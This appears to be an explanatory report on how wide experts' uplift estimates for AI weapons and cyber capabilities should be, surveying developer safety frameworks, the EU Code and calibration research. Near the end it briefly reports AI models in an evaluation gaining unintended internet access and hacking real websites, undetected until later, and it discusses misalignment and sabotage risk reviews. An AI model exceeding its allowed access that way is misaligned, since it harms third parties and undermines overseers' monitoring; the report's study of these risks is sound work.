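# How far to widen expert ranges for dangerous AI capabilities

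## What an evaluator's range is and why its width matters

Companies that develop the most capable AI models test whether the models could help someone cause large-scale harm, such as by making a biological or chemical weapon or hacking a power grid's computers. Letting people attempt attacks with a model's help and counting the successes would be the decisive experiment, but it would be unethical. Developers therefore rely on evaluators. Some are red-teamers, who play the attacker and try to get dangerous help from the model. Others are virologists, chemists, weapons-defence specialists or computer security professionals, who judge how useful that help would be to a real attacker.

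Evaluators judge uplift, which is how much more likely a person is to succeed at a harmful task with access to an AI model than without it. Analysts give it either as a ratio or as a difference in percentage points. The choice matters because the same ratio can describe very different point gains. If a model raises novices' success rate from 1% to 3%, the uplift is threefold, or two points. A rise from 20% to 60% is also threefold, but forty points. Organizations also define uplift differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), researchers at RAND, a policy institute, count any gain in human performance from AI, the UK's AI Safety Institute keeps the term for harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used it for the change from one model version to the next.

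A capability threshold is the level of a dangerous ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards, such as filters that block questions about weapons. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy that ties these thresholds to tests and safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one threshold for models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use such weapons, but it gives no number for "significantly".

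### How much help, how much is too much, and how much harm

People discussing these tests often confuse three quantities: how much uplift a given model provides, how much uplift would be dangerous, and how likely harm is to follow.

Researchers can partly measure a model's uplift by randomly assigning people to work with or without the model, letting both groups use the internet, and comparing their results. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) adds a condition in which the model works alone, which shows whether the person contributed anything or merely passed on the model's answer. The participants cannot do the harmful task itself, so they do a proxy, either harmless laboratory work that requires similar skills or a written plan.

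Both proxies have weaknesses. In the small laboratory trial behind *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), most volunteers without AI completed the protocol, which left little room for uplift to appear. (If 80% of people succeed unaided, the uplift ratio cannot exceed 1.25.) Paper plans avoid that problem, but someone has to estimate whether they would work. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at Amazon in which 527 participants without specialist training planned attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. A pool of 67 experts scored the plans without knowing which ones a model had helped to write. Nobody carried out a plan, so "likelihood of success" in that trial is an expert's estimate, and even this large controlled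 experiment relied on expert judgement for its uplift figure.

The dangerous level of uplift is partly a matter of values. It depends on facts, however hard to establish, about how many people would try an attack and how often they would fail, but also on a judgment about how much extra risk is acceptable in exchange for a useful technology. *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts* (Hanea, Hemming and Nane, 2021) advises analysts to keep facts and values as separate as possible, but concedes that the two often become entangled. They are entangled in threshold-setting. For example, Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material only if the difference between groups was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scoring scale. They also asked whether experts rated at least 10% of sampled conversations as expert-level teaching, a cut-off they chose after discussion with the experts.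 More participants would have made the measured differences more precise, but could not have shown that a tenth was the right threshold. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) finds that companies across the industry have set their thresholds ad hoc and with limited justification.

An expert asked "how much help would be too much?" might answer "somewhere between three and eight times". Part of that range may reflect ignorance about attackers, which an analyst can in principle check and correct for. The rest may reflect indecision about what society should tolerate, which has no true value to estimate. The remedy is to decide first what rate of attacks is tolerable, and then ask a factual question such as "At what uplift would successful attacks become more frequent than one in ten years?"

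Harm depends on more than uplift. Anterola and colleagues write the expected harm from one kind of attack as a product:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

Uplift, as defined above, acts on the middle term. Suppose two groups a year attempt an attack and each has a 1% chance of success, so that one attack succeeds every fifty years on average. A model that multiplies their chances by five raises this to one every ten years. If it also makes an attempt look feasible to eight more groups a year, and they try with the same improved chances, the rate rises to one every two years, with no change in the uplift per attempt. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that frameworks set thresholds for what models can do, but capability is a source of risk rather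 than the risk itself. Historical records help with estimating the baseline, but estimates of how many attackers there will be and how they will respond to a new tool rest mostly on judgement.

### What an expert's range contains

Evaluators do not always give ranges. When Anthropic assessed its model Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, its panel scored uplift from 0 (nothing useful beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights like those of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median was 2. Two chemists thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. According to an outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, the human evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts, three of them for chemistry.

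Scores like these leave out how sure each chemist was. Disagreement between experts can understate the uncertainty, because three people who read the same papers can agree closely and all be wrong. Hanea and colleagues recommend asking each expert for a personal distribution instead, meaning several values with probabilities attached, which takes more effort but captures much more information.

Murray and colleagues, at the research organisation SaferAI, do this by asking each expert for four things about every quantity: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and how confident the expert is, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between the low and the high. The low and high values form the elicited range, and the confidence that the true value lies within it is the stated confidence. The experts answer alone, discuss their reasons as a group, and then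 answer again.

A range means little without the expert's stated confidence that it contains the true value. An expert who gives "1.2 to 3.0 times" at 60% confidence leaves a 40% chance that the true value lies outside the range, compared with 10% if the expert gives the same range at 90% confidence. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), nine cybersecurity specialists varied greatly in how confident they were. Their uplift estimates also varied much more for open-ended quantities, such as the number of attackers, than for probabilities, which must lie between 0 and 1.

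The following sections use one running example with invented numbers. A panel of evaluators estimates the average uplift a certain model gives people with an undergraduate science education who attempt one defined step in making a weapon. Average uplift is the group's success rate with the model divided by its success rate without it. The panel's 90% range is 1.2 to 3.0 times. The developer has decided that stronger safeguards become necessary at 5 times.

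Uplift here is a ratio, so the natural scale is logarithmic, where each doubling covers the same distance. On that scale, the centre of the range is the square root of 1.2 × 3.0, or about 1.9, which is a factor of about 1.6 from either end. The ordinary midpoint, 2.1, is too close to the high end. An expert's best guess may not be at the centre, so the analyst should use the panel's best guess if there is one. This panel gave none, so the analyst uses 1.9 instead.

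### Ignorance, variation and chance

The panel's range expresses ignorance about one number. Two other kinds of spread look very similar on a chart and mean something else.

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, explains the difference between ignorance and randomness with a six-sided die. The player has seen only three of its faces, one with a star and two blank. The roll is random however much the player learns about the die. The hidden faces are already fixed, but the player doesn't know what is on them, so the chance of a star could be anything from one in six to four in six. Looking at those faces would tell the player the exact chance without making the next roll any more predictable. Lohn argues that uncertainty about AI catastrophe comes far more from ignorance than from randomness, because there is so little experience to draw on.

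In uplift estimates, real variation between users or attackers corresponds to the random roll. Suppose everyone starts with the same small chance of success, nine people in ten gain nothing from the model, and the tenth becomes ten times as likely to succeed. The average uplift is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9, the centre of the panel's range. Even if the panel knew this average perfectly and had a range of zero width, a tenth of the users would still be far beyond 5 times. Widening the range would not reveal them. The developer has to decide beforehand whether the threshold applies to the average user or to the most capable tenth, and then ask about that group.

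Murray and colleagues explicitly ask for the expert's uncertainty about the average, not the variation around it. An evaluator who misses this distinction may report the spread between users, say 1 to 10 times, as uncertainty about the average, and the range will look cautious even though it measures how much users differ. Murray and colleagues also warn that ranges for the average will probably understate the total risk where a few extreme cases do most of the damage.

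Sampling error is the spread that arises because an experiment includes only some of the people it might have included. Suppose a trial has 40 people in each group, of whom 4 succeed without the model and 8 succeed with it. The measured uplift is 2.0. The usual formula for a ratio of two success rates gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.65 to 6.1, so the trial is compatible both with a model that hinders people and with one beyond the threshold. With 400 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval narrows to about 1.4 to 2.8. A larger trial predictably reduces sampling error, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty about whether the proxy resembles the real task or whether next year's users will be better at getting answers out of the model. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* therefore treats a single trial as informative about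 one configuration of people, task and model.

An evaluator's range should cover all of these doubts about the average, including the sampling error of any trials the evaluator has read. Someone who has seen only the trial with 40 people in each group and still answers "1.2 to 3.0" must be drawing on other knowledge, and it is fair to ask what that knowledge is.

### From a narrow range to a stretched one

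A single range can't show whether an expert's confidence is justified, because a 90% range is supposed to miss the true value one time in ten. Judging that confidence requires the expert's hit rate over many questions, which is the share of their ranges that contain the true value. If an expert gives twenty ranges at 90% confidence, about eighteen should contain it. If only twelve do, the hit rate is 60%, and the expert is overconfident because the ranges are too narrow for the stated confidence. Psychologists also call this kind of overconfidence overprecision, to distinguish it from having too high an opinion of one's own ability.

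A hit rate can be calculated only for questions whose answers eventually become known. Hanea and colleagues note that one-off events don't meet this requirement. If an expert puts the probability of a particular attack next year at "2% to 10%", whether the attack happens won't reveal if the true probability lay within that range. Average uplift in a defined group is easier to check, since a large enough trial on a proxy task could at least approximate it.

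In research on other subjects, hit rates usually fall short of stated confidence. The simplest correction is to multiply the distance from the best guess to each end of the range by a stretch factor, k. For an uplift in percentage points, the distance is the difference between the two numbers, so at k = 2 a range of 5 to 20 points around a best guess of 10 becomes 0 to 30. Ratios are stretched on the logarithmic scale. If m is the best guess and b is either end of the range, the new end is m × (b/m)^k. With a best guess of 2 times and a range of 1 to 4, each end is a factor of two from the best guess. At k = 2 each end is a factor of four away, and the range becomes 0.5 to 8. The low end describes a model that halves its users' success, which is possible. In the laboratory trial mentioned earlier, the model invented details about the equipment and left volunteers substantially confused.

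In the running example, the upper end of the panel's range is 3, which is 1.6 times the centre, and the threshold is 5, which is 2.6 times the centre. A developer can rely on the gap between them if the ranges of panels like this one contain the true value nine times in ten. If they contain it only half the time, a true 90% range would be a good deal wider and might extend past 5. Whether the threshold is safely distant therefore depends on how far the range should be widened.

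## How AI developers and regulators handle uncertain threshold judgements today

Developers have to decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold even when the evidence is uncertain, and they allow for error in several ways. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, compared the policies that twelve companies had published on such thresholds in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The twelve included Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which have all also signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025), whose safety and security chapter covers the same kind of threshold. The Code is voluntary, but following it is one way for a company to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act.

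### The wording of the thresholds

Anthropic's current policy, version 3.4, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The "significantly help" standard quoted earlier applies to known weapons. For novel ones, Anthropic asks whether the model could replace one of a small number of world-leading experts, so that a well-resourced team could develop and deploy a weapon without recruiting one. According to the footnotes, such a team might have millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from top programmes, "a small number" means hundreds, and the comparison is with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

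Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a threshold, called a critical capability level, that a model reaches if it gives "low to medium resourced actors" enough uplift to add expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets a High threshold for models that give people with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Its higher threshold, Critical, for biology includes helping experts develop dangerous new threats.

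The meaning of an expert's range depends on which of these baselines it uses. Suppose novices succeed at some step 1% of the time without AI, 2% of the time with the best models of 2023, and 6% of the time with a new model. The new model's uplift is sixfold against the first baseline, which is above the running example's threshold of 5, but only threefold against the second, which is below it. An expert who doesn't know which baseline applies may give a careful range for the wrong quantity, and widening that range would not correct the mistake.

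For weapons, all three companies rely on words such as "significantly", "meaningful" and "severe". Anthropic comes closer to a measurable threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold also counts as crossed if Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to advance, over at least three model generations, twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to the research. In that case, it must also be plausible that automation explains much of the doubling. Even with these numbers, "expects" and "plausible" leave someone to judge whether a model has reached the threshold.

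Regulators have mostly let companies word their own thresholds. Under the EU Code, each signatory defines its own measurable risk tiers, based at least on what its models can do, and includes at least one tier that the model has not reached. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds but sets no thresholds for them. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the companies' frameworks served as a foundation for both sets of rules, so it is unsurprising that the rules inherited their open wording.

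### Who decides

At Anthropic, internal specialists assess the risk and draft a report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the company's scaling policy, then make the final decision. They share the decision and colleagues' criticism with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors. The report needs approval from both bodies only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose much of the risk anyway.

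OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff from across the company, recommends safeguards to the leadership. Google DeepMind leaves the decision to "the appropriate governance function" without naming a person or committee, and concedes that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary in an AI risk newsletter, welcomes the latest revision overall but criticises the company for relying on internal judgement with limited accountability to outsiders.

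Anthropic requires external review only when the public version of a risk report omits important information and the report covers a "highly capable" model. A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automated AI research; crossing a weapons threshold is not enough. So if the company's evaluators underestimate a model and wrongly place it below the threshold, Anthropic has no obligation to let outsiders check the estimate. The Trust can still request a review, and Anthropic has invited reviews that its policy did not require. The EU Code is stricter, since signatories must normally bring in independent evaluators and must report their assessments to the EU's AI Office.

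### Acting when danger cannot be ruled out

When the evidence is unclear, companies most commonly strengthen their safeguards unless they can show that stronger ones are unnecessary. Anthropic did this in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. In one of its tests, volunteers drafted plans for acquiring biological weapons, some with only the internet and others with the model as well. The system card, the report published with a new model, gives average scores of 25% without the model and 63% with it, an uplift of about 2.5 times.

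Anthropic compared this result with two values from rough threat modelling. It considered the added risk small for an uplift of up to about 2.8 times and very high from 5 times upwards. The measured uplift was just inside the low-risk range. Anthropic still activated stronger protections, because improved results across its evaluations meant that it could no longer "confidently rule out" that the model would help people with basic technical training to develop such weapons.

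The two values are estimates of how much uplift would be dangerous, while the 2.5 is a measurement of how much the model provides, so the pair is not a range for the model's uplift, though it resembles an elicited one. Anthropic did not state how confident it was in the pair. The gap between the values, a factor of about 1.8, allows for uncertainty about where the danger begins but not for uncertainty in the measurement. The measurement uncertainty could easily have mattered. If the true average without the model had been 20% instead of 25%, the uplift would have been more than 3 times, which is between the two values.

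OpenAI has followed the same principle. In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold for biology, it announced stronger safeguards, more testing and further work with outside experts. Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk* that by December the company was assuming new models could pose a high risk. In August 2026 it slowed the release of Astra, then its next model, because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios (2026) in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*. This doubt was more consequential because OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it deploys a model at the High threshold, but needs them during development as well at the Critical threshold.

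With this approach, it matters less if an evaluator's upper value was too low, because the safeguards are already in place. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5, for example, Anthropic wrote that it would "treat the model as having" the capabilities of its threshold for known weapons, which avoids having to settle whether the model really has them. But a company that applies one set of safeguards to every new model still has to decide whether it can rule out that the model has reached the next threshold, where the safeguards cost more and there is less evidence.

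None of the companies ties "rule out" to a probability. One evaluator might see a 2% chance that a model is over the threshold and another a 20% chance, and both could honestly say they cannot rule it out. Without an agreed figure, the width of an evaluator's range affects the decision in a way that nobody can inspect. Evaluators will rule out a great deal if they are overconfident and nothing if they are very cautious.

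Anthropic reached the limits of the approach in early 2026, when it assessed Claude Opus 4.6 against a threshold for automated AI research in an earlier version of its policy. It concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, but acknowledged that such conclusions now took assessments "more subjective than we would like". It had therefore promised to publish a report on the risk of sabotage for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. Two weeks later the company rewrote the whole policy. According to *Section 2*, a summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the new version puts less emphasis on ruling thresholds in or out and more on assessing the overall risk.

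The change does not remove the need to estimate. In its August 2026 risk report, quoted by Axios, Anthropic wrote that it was "less confident in this assessment" of an unreleased model than before, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. When tests can no longer distinguish between models, assessments depend more on expert judgement, and any errors in how sure the experts are matter more.

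### Warning levels and buffers

A developer can also act at a level below the one it considers dangerous. Google DeepMind uses such levels, which it calls alert thresholds, to flag a model when a later version might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company examines how close the model is to the critical level, with outside experts if necessary, and plans a response. In April 2026 it also added "tracked" capability levels, which mark significant but less severe risks and bring proportionate safeguards.

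Google DeepMind calls the gap between the alert threshold and the critical level a safety buffer, and gives no figure for its size. In the running example, suppose a developer sets its alert at an uplift of 3 times and its threshold at 5. If models can improve by a factor of 1.5 between assessments, one that was just under the alert last time could now be at 4.5. Ordinary progress would then have used up most of the buffer, leaving a factor of about 1.1 for everything else, including the possibility that the evaluators misjudged the model.

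Google DeepMind may also update the alert threshold so that the buffer "remains appropriate", if it finds that the risk is still acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. This is sensible when better evidence shows that the first alert was too low. However, the buffer was supposed to cover possible errors by the same people who judge that distance. If they raise the alert from 3 to 4 after a model scores 3.2, they shrink the buffer from a factor of 1.7 to 1.25 based on their own estimate.

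Anthropic once called for a sixfold "scaling buffer". Under its first policy, from 2023, its tests were supposed to give warning while a model would still need about six times more effective training computation to become dangerous. A year later, Anthropic reported that in one domain it had not designed its tests to establish the buffer, because its techniques could not produce confident predictions of this kind. It had relied on observation and rough forecasts instead. It judged the resulting risk minimal because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale, but expected that it might need quantitative predictions later.

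The sixfold buffer is probably the closest a developer's policy has come to an explicit factor for uncertainty. But it applied to training computation, which has no fixed relationship to uplift. A sixfold increase in computation might double uplift or barely change it. The 2025 version of the policy gave no number for this margin. It allowed Anthropic to deploy a model under its existing safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds.

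### The safety margin in the EU Code

The EU Code requires signatories to include a safety margin appropriate to the risk when they compare a model with their risk tiers. They must consider three sources of error when choosing the margin. The model may become more capable after the assessment. The assessment may be wrong, which is more likely if the testers failed to bring out everything the model could do or if similar assessments have been inaccurate in the past. Attackers may also get around the safeguards.

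The Code's mention of past accuracy is the part most relevant to this report. A company that took it seriously would collect its earlier assessments, check which were right, and set a wider margin if the record was poor. For expert ranges, that means calculating how often past ranges contained the true value and widening future ranges accordingly. The Code does not explain how to do this, and it sets no minimum margin or unit. It also accepts risk estimates in many forms, from a verbal rating such as "moderate" to a full probability distribution. A signatory whose experts give only verbal ratings will find it hard to say how large its margin is, or to show that it has one.

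Google DeepMind's framework includes some of these considerations but not others. It lists factors the company may weigh when assessing the remaining risk, including capability gains after the assessment and the chance that someone will circumvent, deactivate or subvert its safeguards, in wording close to the Code's. The list does not include the accuracy of the company's own earlier assessments. Google DeepMind also tries to give models enough computing power and supporting software in tests to show what later users could get out of them.

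Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, have also recommended margins. Their paper, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), advises developers to set thresholds low enough to allow for uncertainty in risk estimates, and to aim for "good, not perfect" thresholds while data are scarce. The advice is good, but it doesn't specify whether an analyst should act at half the dangerous level or a tenth of it.

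Surveys help even less in deciding how large a margin should be. In *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), 98% of 51 experts from companies, universities and civil society agreed that leading developers should test models for dangerous capabilities before deployment. That agreement shows strong support for testing but doesn't establish what result should count as dangerous. A public survey could reasonably inform the value judgement in a threshold, such as how rare successful attacks should be, but it could not show how much a model helps attackers or how far off an evaluator's estimate of that help is likely to be.

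### How system cards and risk reports present expert judgement

The panel scores for Claude Mythos 5.1 described earlier did not show how sure each expert was, and trials that depend on expert graders can leave a similar gap. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked biologists with PhD-level training but no weapons expertise to plan a catastrophic biological attack. According to *CB Threat Models*, another summary of that model's system card, no participant produced a plan that the graders considered both highly uplifted by the model and credibly executable. This is reassuring, but less so if few people took part. If a trial has 30 participants and none succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 10% at 95% confidence. With 300 participants, the limit would be about 1%. These limits account only for sampling error, not for the possibility that graders fail to recognise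 a workable plan.

Anthropic expresses many of its broader judgements in words. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes severe misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive as "very unlikely" in its headings, and catastrophic harm from it as "somewhat likely to be mitigated". A misaligned model is, roughly, one that acts in ways its developers or a reasonable person would object to. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company breaks the risk down into the probability of such misalignment, the harm expected if it occurs, and the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

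Multiplying these quantities is a sound method, but when they are expressed in words, readers can reasonably arrive at very different results. One reader might take "very unlikely" to mean 1% and assume that safeguards fail to prevent 30% of the harm. Another might read the same phrases as 10% and 50%. The first reader's expected harm is 0.3% of the full catastrophe and the second's is 5%, roughly seventeen times as much.

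The same report does contain an adjustment that resembles widening. Anthropic's claims together implied that the risk from misalignment was "very low", but the company rated it "low" because of increased uncertainty. Mowshowitz thought this was right, although he found several of the supporting arguments weak. Raising the rating by one step is a cautious way to allow for the possibility that the whole argument might be less reliable than its parts suggest. But a reader can't tell whether one step means twice the risk or ten times, or how much uncertainty would have justified two steps. Because the adjustment applies to the final rating, a reader also can't trace it back to any estimate that seemed too confident.

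### What METR could conclude from Anthropic's evidence

METR has reviewed two sections of the August report, with very different access to the evidence for each. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the report for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they described as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions after receiving its comments.

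Reviewers working on these terms can check whether a developer's conclusions follow from the evidence it presents, but not whether the developer left something important out or misread its own results. Readers of the redacted public version have even less evidence to judge by. An analyst who receives experts' ranges should therefore ask what each expert was allowed to see, because two ranges of equal width can be based on very different evidence.

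Better access to a developer's data does not always settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, the reviewers had extensive non-public data and a private version of the report. They agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. These findings are compatible, because an early-warning threshold is supposed to be crossed before models become dangerous. But if well-informed reviewers can conclude only that a crossing is plausible, the decision depends on how the developer handles that uncertainty.

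### Ranges, stated confidence and widening

None of the three frameworks contains a stretch factor or any other number for widening an expert's range, and neither does the EU Code. The system cards and risk reports discussed here give expert judgements of uplift as scores, medians, grades and verbal ratings, without the low value, high value and stated confidence that a stretch factor requires. SaferAI's risk models, in which every range comes with the expert's stated confidence, show that specialists in these fields can supply this information when asked.

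The buffers and precautions described above may still compensate for ranges that are too narrow. It is impossible to tell whether they compensate enough, because the companies do not separate the allowance for expert error from the allowances for future progress, weak testing and failing safeguards. A developer's total margin could be large but include almost nothing for overconfidence.

To estimate the allowance from its own experience, a company would need a record of past judgements and how they turned out. Anthropic has committed to reviewing changes in its safeguards, decisions to use new models internally and goals it failed to meet, among other things, in each risk report, but not the accuracy of its earlier risk estimates. Mowshowitz points to one relevant case, an evaluation in which Anthropic's models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites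 in three incidents, which the company discovered only in a later review. That episode counts against any earlier confidence that its monitoring would catch such things quickly, but one case can't show how often such judgements are right. That evidence has to come from fields where researchers have compared large numbers of expert ranges with the truth.

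## How often people's ranges contain the true value

Psychologists have studied hit rates, the share of people's ranges that contain the true value, since the 1960s. They usually ask people for 90% ranges on quantities the researchers already know, such as the length of the Nile. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, put the usual hit rate at 30% to 60%. Moore and Healy, who surveyed research on several kinds of overconfidence, put it below 50%. At a hit rate of 50%, true values fall outside the ranges five times as often as people's stated confidence implies.

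Decision analysts often need experts to put probabilities on unknown quantities. *A progress report on the training of probability assessors* (Alpert and Raiffa, 1982), some of the earliest work on the subject, examined how well people do this without training. Participants' ranges were too narrow, and training helped only modestly, as it has in many later studies.

Such errors can be expensive outside the laboratory. McKenzie and colleagues describe a leading American manufacturer that asked its marketing staff for a range of likely sales so that it could plan a new factory. Demand exceeded the range, and the factory could not keep up.

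### Whether experts do better

McKenzie and colleagues tested whether people's ranges contain the true value more often in their own field. They asked 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, and 43 information technology professionals the same 40 questions, half about the university and half about the IT industry, so everyone was an expert on one half and a novice on the other. The researchers asked for 90% ranges and told participants to expect about four to miss the true value, but on average about 24 did.

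When the answer was a percentage, experts had a hit rate of 44% and novices 41%, a difference that could easily be chance. The experts knew more, since the middle of their ranges was closer to the truth, but their ranges were also narrower, so they contained the true value about as often as the novices' did. If an expert's typical error is half a novice's and the expert's range is also half as wide, the two will have the same hit rate. When the answer was a quantity, such as a company's revenue, experts did slightly better, at 43% against 36%. The researchers suspect that this was because the novices struggled with the large figures in the IT questions, where the average was 27 billion.

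In a second experiment, 136 other students predicted the results for the percentage questions. They expected a hit rate of 48% from novices, which was close, and 75% from experts, which was too high. A manager at an AI company could easily make the same mistake with a virologist's range. The virologist's best guess probably deserves more trust than a layperson's, but their claim to be 90% sure may be no more reliable.

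The IT professionals knew their industry, but estimating such figures was not part of their job. Professionals who make forecasts for a living have not done much better, according to the studies that McKenzie and colleagues review. In one, managers and specialists in advertising, petroleum and money management gave 90% and 95% ranges for questions in their own fields, and typically 40% to 60% of the ranges contained the answer. In another, professional currency forecasters and well-informed amateurs gave 90% ranges for exchange rates a day and a week ahead. Between 40% and 56% of these ranges contained the actual rate, with no difference between the groups. *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* (Kelly and Mandel, 2024) also lists corporate executives forecasting the stock market among the groups that researchers have found overconfident.

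Auditors are the main exception. In a 1982 study, their 98% ranges for the balances of company accounts contained the true value 93% of the time, and their 50% and 80% ranges were too wide. However, the researchers had first trained them in detail, asked for several points of each distribution instead of a single range, and let them revise their answers after discussion, so it is unclear how much of their success came from knowing about accounts.

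Weather forecasters, racetrack bettors and experienced bridge players also judge their own accuracy well, mostly when giving probabilities of events. Kelly and Mandel point out that all of them soon learn whether they were right. Evaluators of dangerous AI capabilities hardly ever do. These evaluators also resemble the IT professionals more than the auditors, because they know their subject but rarely estimate the quantity they are asked about. A chemist, for example, may have spent decades on synthesis without ever estimating by what factor a chatbot raises a novice's chance of success.

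### Errors in scientific measurements

Ranges calculated from measurements can also be too narrow. Henrion and Fischhoff showed in 1986 that physicists had repeatedly underestimated the uncertainty in constants such as the speed of light, even though they calculate uncertainty from repeated readings and from what they know about their instruments.

Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, extended the comparison to 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities in medicine, nuclear physics, particle physics and comparisons between laboratories. For pairs of measurements of the same quantity, he divided the difference by the combined uncertainty. If scientists estimated uncertainty correctly and their errors followed a normal distribution, about 5% of pairs would differ by more than twice the combined uncertainty, and fewer than one in a million by more than five times. The table gives Bailey's results, with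 a row for physical constants. The last column is the multiple of the combined uncertainty within which 95% of the differences fell.

| Measurements | Differ by more than 2 times | Differ by more than 5 times | Multiple that covers 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected from the bell curve | 5% | 0.00006% | 2.0 |
| Medicine | 18% | 2.0% | 3.5 |
| Particle physics | 16% | 2.4% | 3.7 |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 3.3% | 4.0 |
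| Physical constants | 22% | 7.8% | 7.2 |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 35% | 12% | 9.0 |

Moderate errors were three to seven times as common as they should have been, and very large errors were roughly 30,000 to 200,000 times as common as they should have been. For physical constants, a range meant to cover 68% of cases needed less than doubling, but one meant to cover 95% needed to be almost four times as wide. Widening ranges by a factor that works at one confidence level may therefore be far too little at a higher one.

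Bailey attributes many of the large disagreements to mistakes and to influences nobody had thought of. For the first five years of the Large Electron Positron collider near Geneva, physicists did not realise that passing trains were affecting their measurements of a particle's mass. Current leaked from the railway's electric line and flowed through the collider's vacuum pipe, which changed the magnetic field. Taking more data would not have revealed this, because the trains would have affected the new measurements too.

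The laboratories in the last row disagreed most, although many of them measured simple things such as a standard weight. Unlike most of the physicists and medical researchers, they did not know what answer to expect or what the others had found. Bailey notes that such expectations can influence results that are supposed to be independent. So when everyone in a field knows the accepted value, close agreement may make the field's measurements look better than they are.

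The confidence interval from an uplift trial, which covers only sampling error, is open to the same kind of surprise.

### Why people's ranges are too narrow

Psychologists have proposed several explanations, which make different predictions about how wide people's ranges will be.

People may estimate a quantity by recalling a few similar cases and treating their spread as the spread of all possibilities. Small samples tend to leave out the extremes. If someone thinks of four comparable cities and uses the smallest and largest populations as a range, a fifth city of the same kind has only a 60% chance of falling inside it. For n cases the chance is (n − 1)/(n + 1), so reaching 90% would take 19 cities. The width of the range would then depend on how many cases come to mind, however careful the person tries to be. If the limit is how many cases people can keep in mind at once, rather than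 how many they know, experts would do no better than novices.

This explanation also predicts that people will be better at judging a range than at producing one, because even in a small sample, the share of cases that fall inside a given range is about right on average. Two experiments in *Subjective Probability Intervals* (Winman, Hansson and Juslin, 2004) confirmed this. Participants were overconfident when they produced ranges, but this overconfidence almost disappeared when they judged the probability that the same ranges contained the answer.

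Another possibility is that people give narrow ranges because they would rather be informative than safe. An estate agent who predicts that a house will sell for "$200,000 to $800,000" will almost certainly be right, but that range is useless to a buyer. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that many people would prefer "$480,000 to $520,000" even if the house then sold for $525,000. Listeners can see at once whether a range is informative, but they may wait years to learn whether it was correct, and they need many more ranges to learn whether the speaker's 90% ranges are right 90% of the time. Experts in particular get more encouragement to be precise than to be right nine times in ten. If this is the cause, we would expect the width of a range to depend on what the listener would find useful and hardly at all on the stated confidence, and experts to use their extra knowledge to narrow their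 ranges, as they did on the percentage questions.

The philosophers Dorst and Mandelkern make the most detailed case for this view in *The case for overconfidence is overstated*. They cite a study in which people's 99% ranges were not statistically significantly wider than their 75% ranges. If both ranges reflected what people believed, they would have to think the answer had nearly a one-in-four chance of lying just outside the 75% range and almost no chance of lying further away. That is implausible for something like the population of a country.

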